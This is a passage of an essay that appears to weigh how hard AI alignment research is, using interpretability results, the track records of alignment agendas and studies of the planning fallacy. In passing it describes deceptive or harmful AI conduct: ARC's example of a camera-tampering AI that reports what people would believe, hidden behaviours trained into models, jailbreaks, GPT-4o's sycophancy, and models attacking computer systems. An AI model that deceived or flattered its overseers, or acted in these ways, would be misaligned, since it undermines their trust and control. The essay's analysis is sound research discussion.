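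- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The third result is the most impressive, because a vague description would not help anyone write such text. The 95 percent figure is less informative, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron fired in one passage in a thousand, a judge with a 5 percent error rate on both firing and non-firing passages would wrongly flag more than 50 passages for every one flagged correctly.

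Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 added the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The two subjects that trigger this neuron are unrelated, but it contributes the same word each time.

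Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some parts of a text can corrupt the lens's readings, so the 1 percent depends partly on how well the lens works.

### Objections to the new results

The best direct test of Goodfire's numbers is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by a group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026). Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model. The group ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It measured how many neurons each model needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

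| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 600 million, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed still rose because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell. Counting all active neurons makes even the model that Goodfire tested look less sparse. That model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one shared group that it always uses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared group untouched. With that group included, their rule keeps about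 18 percent of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8 percent they reported.

These numbers make a complete explanation look harder as models grow. They matter less for explaining one behaviour at a time, since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for verb agreement. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's main claim, because a neuron could be one of 286,000 that a model needs and still have a single clear job. It plans a labelling study to check the 90 percent figure.

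Others object to the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so a description that works on familiar text may fail where they need it most. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Tigges and colleagues partly answered this objection by making neurons fire with newly written text. However, they wrote that text to match the descriptions, and a jailbreak might make a neuron fire for a reason its description leaves out.

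Some of the criticism is about terminology. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, the first author of the DeepMind announcement, thinks Cammarata stretches "readable" too far. A comparison with the 2023 results shows that the studies do measure different things.

| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
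| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | Neurons that GPT-4 could explain, on the most generous measure | About 1.7 percent |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | A person's rating from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90 percent |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Open language models | Cases with two unrelated contributions at once | About 1 percent or less |

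### Did the field leave neurons too early?

Some of the evidence against treating neurons as the basic unit of analysis was thin. The original example of superposition in an image model was a single circuit, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, never saw another and knows of no other published example. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network used that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature in them.

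Arora and colleagues corrected a flawed comparison. Most of their improvement came from measuring activations instead of mixed outputs, which required no new technology. Someone could have made the same check years earlier with little effort, before teams devoted much of 2024 to autoencoders.

Still, the researchers of 2023 had good reasons to look beyond individual neurons. Neither a human rater nor GPT-4 could explain most neurons, whereas Tigges and colleagues had AI agents that could run experiments on each one. The models also differed in size, and a network with 512 neurons benefits far more from using each one for several jobs than a network with a million does. Bricken and colleagues were probably right about their small model, and their example of the on-off neuron still explains why some polysemantic neurons should exist. But it was a mistake to assume that the neurons of much larger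 models would stay unreadable when better tools arrived.

The same caution applies to the new optimism. Cammarata and Tigges both work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and their studies are only weeks old. Supporting results from Arora and colleagues and from the Anthropic fellows make it likely that neurons are far more readable than people thought in 2023, but nobody outside Goodfire has yet reproduced the 90 percent figure.

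### Readable parts and the safety goal

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, researchers would have a description of each part but would still need to know how the parts combine, just as someone who knew every employee's job title at a company wouldn't know whether its accounts were honest. Amodei raised the same difficulty in 2025, when he asked "So what?" after imagining that we knew all of a model's concepts and circuits.

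This helps explain why estimates of present understanding differ so widely. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible if Hilton is measuring understanding of how the parts work together. Potts, a professor at Stanford, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier.

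In 2025 Potts complained that interpretability had no convincing success in safety. The example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required identifying a circuit inside the model.

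Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether readable neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other methods had supposedly made to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of those methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

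They also compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron before the modification, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model. This is closer to the diagnosis that Amodei described. But the comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the harmful tendency, which an auditor would not have if the tendency had developed during the model's original training.

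## Other alignment agendas that set dates or gave odds

Interpretability researchers can at least test whether their description of a neuron predicts when it fires. Most other alignment agendas aim to develop methods for systems that don't exist yet, and few of their leaders have published estimates that anyone can check. MIRI, OpenAI's Superalignment team, the researcher John Wentworth, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have each left at least a partial record of such estimates.

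### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI's first estimate was that alignment would take no work. According to MIRI, its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, because they assumed that greater intelligence means greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

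In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new research programme, much of which it kept secret. Nate Soares, then its executive director, said he was most excited about the search for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method used to train today's neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the programme but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that the programme had made less concrete progress than expected.

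Soares did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. If the team had executed badly, others might succeed with the same ideas, and if the theory was flawed, a different approach might work. Only the difficulty of the subject would make success less likely for everyone who works on alignment. Because so much of the research was secret, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

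Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human abilities) might arrive. That judgement depends on the time left as well as the pace of research. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had led some of them to think that dangerous AI would need fewer further advances. By December 2024 MIRI was writing that the field had moved "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Some of that pessimism came from the new models, which were evidence of how fast AI was advancing but not of how much work alignment would take.

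One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update replied that people might solve technical alignment within ten years. By that reader's rough count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dispensed with it. This is a fair objection to concluding that a problem is hard because a few like-minded people failed to solve it. But the physicists had no deadline, and their example doesn't show how often such a breakthrough comes in time to meet one.

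Another commenter, orthonormal, suggested that if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI forecasts, people should trust MIRI's views on other subjects less too.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align much more capable systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI's definition of success, given in a footnote, included evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

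That definition is useful but demanding. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he was less worried about systems being badly aligned than about nobody knowing how well aligned they were.

Leike explained that the team chose four years because it was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. The date was therefore a goal, set partly by when people might need the answer. He also gave interim dates:

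- By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering.
- By mid-2026 the automated researcher should be mostly finished, if AI models were capable enough.
- By mid-2027 the team should have solved the problem for superintelligence.

The condition about capable models mattered because the team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough. If later models also fell short, Leike said, the project would take longer, but the problem would be less urgent. This is sensible planning, but it means a missed date would count against the team only if capable models had arrived.

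The team lasted less than a year (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had received far less than the promised 20 percent, from a budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

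Like the American fusion planners of 1976, the team had said what resources it needed and did not get them. The fusion planners depended on Congress, whereas OpenAI broke its own promise. The team's closure is good evidence about how far to trust a company's promise of resources, but very weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It counts slightly against that estimate, because management might have found it harder to withhold resources from a team with spectacular results.

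OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nearly two years after Leike's date for a mostly finished alignment researcher. The final date, mid-2027, has not arrived, but the wider community is far from convinced that anyone has a solution. Irving, HT and colleagues announced a large new alignment nonprofit in *Sequent* because they thought it was unclear whether alignment would be ready in time for superintelligence.

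### Wentworth's plan and its yearly reviews

John Wentworth's record is the most detailed of the four because he has reviewed his plan around the end of every year since 2021. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) started from the view that researchers are fundamentally confused about what an agent is and what human values are. He wanted to begin by studying abstraction, which is how a mind summarises a complicated system in a few concepts.

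His standard example is a box of gas. Collisions quickly scramble the details of each molecule's motion, until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. Any observer, whether human, alien or machine, would do best to track those quantities. If concepts such as "tree" are natural in the same way, an AI should have them too, and researchers could learn to find them inside it.

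Wentworth gave this plan "better than a 50/50 chance" of working in time, although his median guess for AGI's arrival was 10 to 15 years away. An obvious objection was MIRI's slow progress on similar theory. He answered that MIRI had asked slightly wrong questions. For example, it studied self-copying agents by asking what they could prove about their successors, while he would have treated the problem as a simple model of evolution and checked that model against living things. This answer removed the most similar past effort from his reference class. His reason was specific and may be correct, but the founders of most new approaches can explain why their predecessors failed.

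A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (Wentworth, 2022), he revealed that his inside-view estimate had been about eight years, with three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. The published odds were an outside view that allowed for the planning fallacy. They imply that he extended the eight years to 15 at most, less than double. The textbook team took four times as long as it expected, although people retell that story because the overrun was so large.

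| Wentworth's estimate | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| The field converges on decoding what networks represent (40 percent) | 2022 | 2023 to 2024 | By late 2024 he had largely given up hope of a shared approach |
| A workable paradigm, with agreed questions and tools | 2021 | About the end of 2026 | Still looking for the next step in late 2025 |
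| The whole plan, on the inside view | 2021 | About 2029 | Open |
| Success before AGI (above 50 percent) | 2021 | Before AGI | He lowered it to below 50 percent in late 2024 |

The second line isn't a forecasting failure, because events with a 40 percent chance usually don't happen. The first line is more revealing. By 2022 Wentworth had missed the one product in his plan that had a date, partly because he spent time on conferences and training. He still felt that progress matched his eight-year estimate, and he became slightly more optimistic. He noted that theory was moving faster than expected and practice more slowly, and called this a potential red flag. About a year later he and a collaborator spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. The editor did not work very well, and they later considered the project a major mistake.

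His goal has also changed. In 2021 he wanted an AI that learned human values and acted on them, but by *The Plan − 2023 Version* he wanted to look through an AI's own concepts for a good target. The change may well be an improvement, but it makes the original odds harder to score.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes a mathematical account of which information about a system is worth summarising. He says one could reasonably call it the first rigorous foothold on the problem, and describes the search for the next one as "wide open". One reader replied that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress for someone who believed he was so close, but admitted they had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024.

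### ARC and the problem of latent knowledge

ARC chose the narrower problem of training an AI to report what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that predicts what security cameras will show and picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the AI would in some sense know about the tampering. The obvious way to train it to report this is to reward correct answers to questions that people can check. But an AI could earn the same rewards by learning to say whatever a person watching the footage would believe.

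ARC presented the problem as part of a plan to solve alignment in the worst case, so a method that worked only on typical systems would not be enough. In early 2022 it offered prizes for proposed solutions and received 197. ARC gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. None of the proposals solved the problem, and ARC later published a paper about a more basic open problem, how to reason about quantities assumed to be independent until shown otherwise.

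More recent reports are encouraging but hard to score. Neyman, who works at ARC, writes that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022, though that could still be slow relative to the work that remains. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and is "excited about our chances".

Neyman credits the improvement to a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. Random sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. ARC wants to get a better estimate by analysing the network's structure. ARC says that this line of thought has produced many concrete technical problems over about 15 months. The goal also gives the agenda a measurable standard. The error of random sampling is well understood (it halves when the number of samples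 quadruples), so ARC can check whether a method has a lower error for the same amount of computing. If ARC succeeds, it will still have to get from estimating average outputs to detecting a deceptive model.

### Which endings are evidence about difficulty

The way an agenda ended is evidence about its tractability only if an easier problem would have made that ending less likely. These cases differ a great deal in how well they meet that condition.

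| What happened | Example | Evidence about tractability |
|---|---|---|
| A result refuted the approach | No whole agenda here | Would be strong evidence against the approach |
| Its leaders judged it too slow | MIRI's 2017 programme | Moderate, after allowing for the deadline |
| New AI systems overtook it | Partly MIRI's 2017 programme | Weak, since the ideas may have been sound |
| The organisation stopped it | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Very weak |
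| It continues after missed or revised targets | Wentworth's plan | Weak to moderate, depending on the target |

MIRI's programme appears twice because it had two problems. Its leaders saw too little progress, which is evidence that the approach was hard. MIRI was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent while other groups used gradient descent to build increasingly capable models. Even a sound alternative would have been of limited use if those groups reached dangerous AI first.

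None of these agendas was refuted, though a refutation would be the most useful outcome for other researchers. A proof or a decisive experiment gives everyone a reason to avoid an approach, whereas "we lost hope" requires them to trust the judgement of the people who lost it. MIRI's earlier work on corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction, came closer to a refutation. Its attempts to define the property mathematically conflicted with the standard theory of rational choice. But when Wentworth reread those results in 2022, he thought they showed mainly that a few hacks had failed, and he concluded that corrigibility might still be a coherent concept.

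### Did human values turn out to be easy?

Getting a machine to grasp ordinary human values is the best candidate for an alignment problem that proved easier than expected. In a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Each correction to the wish leaves out something else that matters, because people care about many things they never think to list.

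Language models handle this wish easily. When asked for help getting a person out of a fire, a model responds on the assumption that the person should survive. It learned this from text, as it learned the facts needed to understand Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this success counted against MIRI's earlier writings. He read them as treating the specification of human values in a form a machine could use as a major difficulty, and he argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand human values, but doubted that it would care about them. Barnett answered that he had not accused them of predicting that machines would fail to understand human values. His point was that a usable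 way to judge outcomes had arrived before machines became too powerful to correct.

The older writings support part of each account. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that understands what its programmers meant but still pursues the goal they actually gave it, so the distinction between knowing and caring predates GPT-4. But researchers did expect that getting an AI to know what people want would be harder than it was. As late as 2021, Wentworth listed what human values are among the field's basic confusions, and hoped new theory would let researchers ask whether a model had any notion of them. The dispute persists partly because the early texts were arguments rather than dated forecasts, so each side can choose which passages to count.

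Barnett's point is evidence that one part of the problem has become easier, since researchers no longer need to write out human values by hand and can use a model's judgement to help train or check another model. It is much weaker evidence that models will act well, because a model can know what people approve of and still act badly, as a con artist does. Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems in 2026, although they could presumably have explained why people object to that.

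It is also unclear how far the agreement between people and models extends. The reader who criticised Wentworth's progress in 2025 argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. If so, a model could match people's judgements in familiar cases but differ on choices nobody has faced before.

### A small and self-selected record

These cases can't supply a base rate for alignment agendas. There are only four, none has reached its goal, and the most important deadlines are still ahead. They are also unusual because they have a public record at all. A reader of Wentworth's 2022 review praised it because annual reflections by someone working full-time on alignment had been "sorely lacking". Researchers who quietly drop an idea rarely publish a date for it beforehand or an explanation afterwards.

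The cases are also not independent. Wentworth noted that by early 2022 he, Paul Christiano of ARC and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI were all working on roughly the same problem, how to match an AI's concepts with human ones. He took this as a sign that a paradigm was forming. It could also mean that people who read each other's work had come to share assumptions.

The benefit of spreading money across several agendas depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. Irving and colleagues plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", in the hope that one success would be enough. If a funder backs five independent bets, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent. If all five depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is still 10 percent.

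## Experiments on how people estimate their own work

Four alignment agendas are too few to show how badly people usually misjudge their own work. Psychologists can study this with tasks that take days or months, because they can record every forecast beforehand and check it afterwards.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that they published as a journal article in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. They attributed this to relying on the inside view, as Kahneman's textbook team had done.

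A detailed plan tends to produce a completion date that is too early, because many things have to go right for the plan to hold. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. People who know this often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they add too little, because they start from the original date and stay close to it.

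People are also too sure of their estimates. In most studies, when people gave a range they were 98 percent certain contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it more than 25 percent of the time, rather than 2 percent. But weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature were well calibrated, probably because forecasters face similar situations repeatedly and soon learn the result.

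### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies with university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three forecasts. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

| Forecast | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
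|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 11 percent |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30 percent |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49 percent |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The overrun ratio for the best estimates is 55.5 divided by 33.9, or about 1.6. Even the worst-case forecasts were slightly too short on average. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true ratio is higher.

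The forecasts were still informative. Students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did take longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

Students were also optimistic about ordinary tasks that they planned to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. These tasks took about 1.8 times as long as predicted, again not counting those never finished. The students had been 74 percent sure of meeting their predictions for academic work, but met only 37 percent of them. Outside deadlines had more influence on when they finished. Students with a deadline predicted they would need 5.9 days and took 11.0, just inside the average deadline of 12.9.

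To learn what people consider when they predict, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud. On average, 74 percent of a student's thoughts were about the future, and almost all of these described the work going to plan. Only 3 percent of thoughts were about possible problems, and 7 percent were about past experience, mostly past successes. When students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to give temporary reasons that applied only to that project. They were less likely to explain a friend's lateness this way.

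The next experiment tested whether thinking about the past would correct the bias. The researchers gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out what finish date this experience implied for the tutorial, and described a plausible way they might finish then.

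| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29 percent | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38 percent | 2.0 days |
| Recalled the past and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60 percent | 1.9 days |

Recalling past work made little difference to students' estimates unless they also applied it to the task. When they did, the estimates were no longer optimistic overall, but the errors were as large as before, and estimates were too long about as often as too short. A funder who used this method on a hundred projects would get a better estimate of the total time, but would know no more about which projects would be late.

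Outsiders didn't do better. When other students learned about a participant's plans or past record, they predicted 8.5 days on average for work that took 6.8. The participants had predicted 5.5. Reviewers of a grant proposal are in a similar position, so they may be right to doubt the applicants' schedule but still overestimate how long the work will take.

### Why people underestimate

The spoken thoughts and the tutorial experiment both support the idea that people neglect past cases. Buehler and colleagues concede that the third group had to imagine a slower course of events, which alone might have made their predictions later. In a doctoral thesis, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of a task estimated its duration more accurately, and argued that people do take experience into account. These findings are compatible because Thomas's participants estimated how long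 a task would take, whereas the tutorial always took about an hour and the students misjudged when they would do it.

People might also consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were, as the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005. If they are right, a written record of past durations should help more than a reminder to think about the past. The tutorial experiment shows that memory can also mislead in the other direction. Students recalled usually finishing assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days before its deadline.

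People may also overlook parts of the task. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people gave longer estimates after listing the components of jobs such as formatting a document. Kahneman and Tversky had warned that breaking a cost into components encourages the inside view. Both can be right, because a list reminds people of steps they know about but omits those they haven't thought of. The laboratory in the invented breath sensor example could have listed every part of its chip and still missed the drift in humid air.

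Finally, people may deliberately give an early date to win approval. Buehler and colleagues tested a mild version of this motive by telling some students that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the others. The desire to look good therefore can't explain much of the bias among students, though this may not apply to people who are trying to win a contract.

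### Reference-class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks forecasters often deliberately understate costs when contracts and public money are at stake. He and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Overruns had not shrunk over 70 years, and Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes in that time.

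Overruns can also occur without bias or dishonesty if funders prefer the quickest or cheapest proposal. Suppose five teams each face ten years of work, and each independently estimates eight, ten or twelve years with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of the five will be eight years about 87 percent of the time. A funder who always chooses the fastest plan will therefore find that most projects take 25 percent longer than estimated.

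Reference-class forecasting is a way to correct for all of these causes without knowing which one is at work. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps, using the example of a publisher who wants to forecast a book's sales:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Find out how members of the class did. Suppose they sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher expects 12,000.
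4. Judge how well such estimates predict results. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80 percent of the time, a rough measure of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.
5. Move the estimate towards the average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

A publisher who could do no better than guess would have a predictability of 0, and should forecast 4,000 copies for every book.

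In Flyvbjerg's simpler version for construction, planners add a percentage to their estimate, based on past overruns and the risk they will accept. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, railway planners would add 40 percent if they accepted an even chance of an overrun, and 57 percent if they accepted a one-in-five chance. In an early use of the method, for a tram line in Edinburgh, adding 57 percent raised the estimate from £255 million to £400 million. The line that opened in 2014, on much of the same route, cost £776 million. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, but the correction was still much too small.

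Critics such as the construction researcher Peter Love object that Flyvbjerg measured overruns from the decision to build, before designers had settled on what to build, so some of the extra cost paid for a larger project. A fixed addition can also encourage manipulation, because planners who know the ministry will add 57 percent have a reason to lower their own figures first.

People can also trust the reference class too much. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to accept the outside view even when its answer "sounds hideously long" and ignores what is special about their task. This is good advice when the past cases are similar enough. But if the students with the tutorial had assumed they would finish as close to the deadline as they remembered finishing before, they would have been far too pessimistic.

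### Medical researchers and their own trials

Clinical trials are closer to open research, because nobody knows beforehand whether the treatment will work. Optimism about recruiting patients is so common that it has inspired mock laws. Under Muench's Third Law, quoted in *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment*, the number of cases promised for a study must be divided by at least ten.

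Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, measured this optimism directly. They wrote to the lead researchers of 4,443 newly registered trials. Before the results were known, 740 replied with the probability of several outcomes for their own trial.

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Base rate from other trials | Trials scored |
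|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit | 60 percent | 43 percent | 48 percent | 104 |
| Enough patients recruited | 79 percent | 43 percent | 54 percent | 281 |
| Finished on time | 72 percent | 13 percent | 27 percent | 536 |

Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on benefit, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing. Forecasting the base rate for every trial would have scored 0.14 on timing.

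The investigators were better at predicting whether their trials would show a benefit than whether they would finish on time. If we pick at random one trial that showed a benefit and one that didn't, there is about a 76 percent chance that the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability of benefit. The equivalent figure for finishing on time was 55 percent, barely better than chance.

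The base rate for timing was itself too optimistic, probably because it came only from trials with a recorded completion date. This left out trials that were still running, many of which were late. Any reference class built from finished projects has the same problem, and it is worse for research agendas because some never reach their goal.

Only 17 percent of the investigators replied, and they had no financial reason to be accurate. Some may have wanted to sound confident about their own trial, which could explain part of the optimism but is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 72 and 13 percent.

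### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

In a trial run by the AI evaluation organisation METR, programmers misjudged their own speed even after they had finished working. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task.

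The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had reduced their time by 20 percent. If people misjudge the past this badly, experience alone won't improve their forecasts.

Experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent time saving and machine learning researchers 38 percent, although Becker and colleagues offered them more money for more accurate answers. As with the theses, the programmers' forecasts were generally longer for tasks that took longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI.

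The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers left some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI.

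Later evidence points to substantial gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

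The estimates programmers made in early 2025 were therefore wrong for the tools they had but much more accurate for the tools that soon followed. Self-reports remain a poor way to measure the gain from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an elaborate data display. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value.

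### From theses to open research problems

The students and programmers worked on tasks that people knew how to do. Students finish honours theses every year and run late mainly because of other commitments and small setbacks. A research agenda can also run late because nobody knows how to solve the problem. The overrun ratios of 1.6 to 1.8 are therefore better treated as a lower limit for open problems than as a typical figure. Wentworth's allowance for the planning fallacy, which less than doubled his inside-view estimate, would have been sensible for an honours thesis but may be too small for a research agenda.

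The students' deadlines also limited how late they could be. A research agenda rarely has an outside deadline, and fusion schedules show how far a date can slip without one. Researchers also don't get the regular feedback that made weather forecasters well calibrated, because someone who works on ten-year agendas will see only a few of them end.

Kahneman and Tversky did not expect their method to work for every problem. They considered forecasting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases. But they suggested that development projects in different technologies might be easier to compare by their percentage overruns than by their costs, because the habits that make planning unrealistic are common to many kinds of project. On this reasoning, machine translation and fusion could belong to the same reference class, and so could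 forecasts about whole fields.

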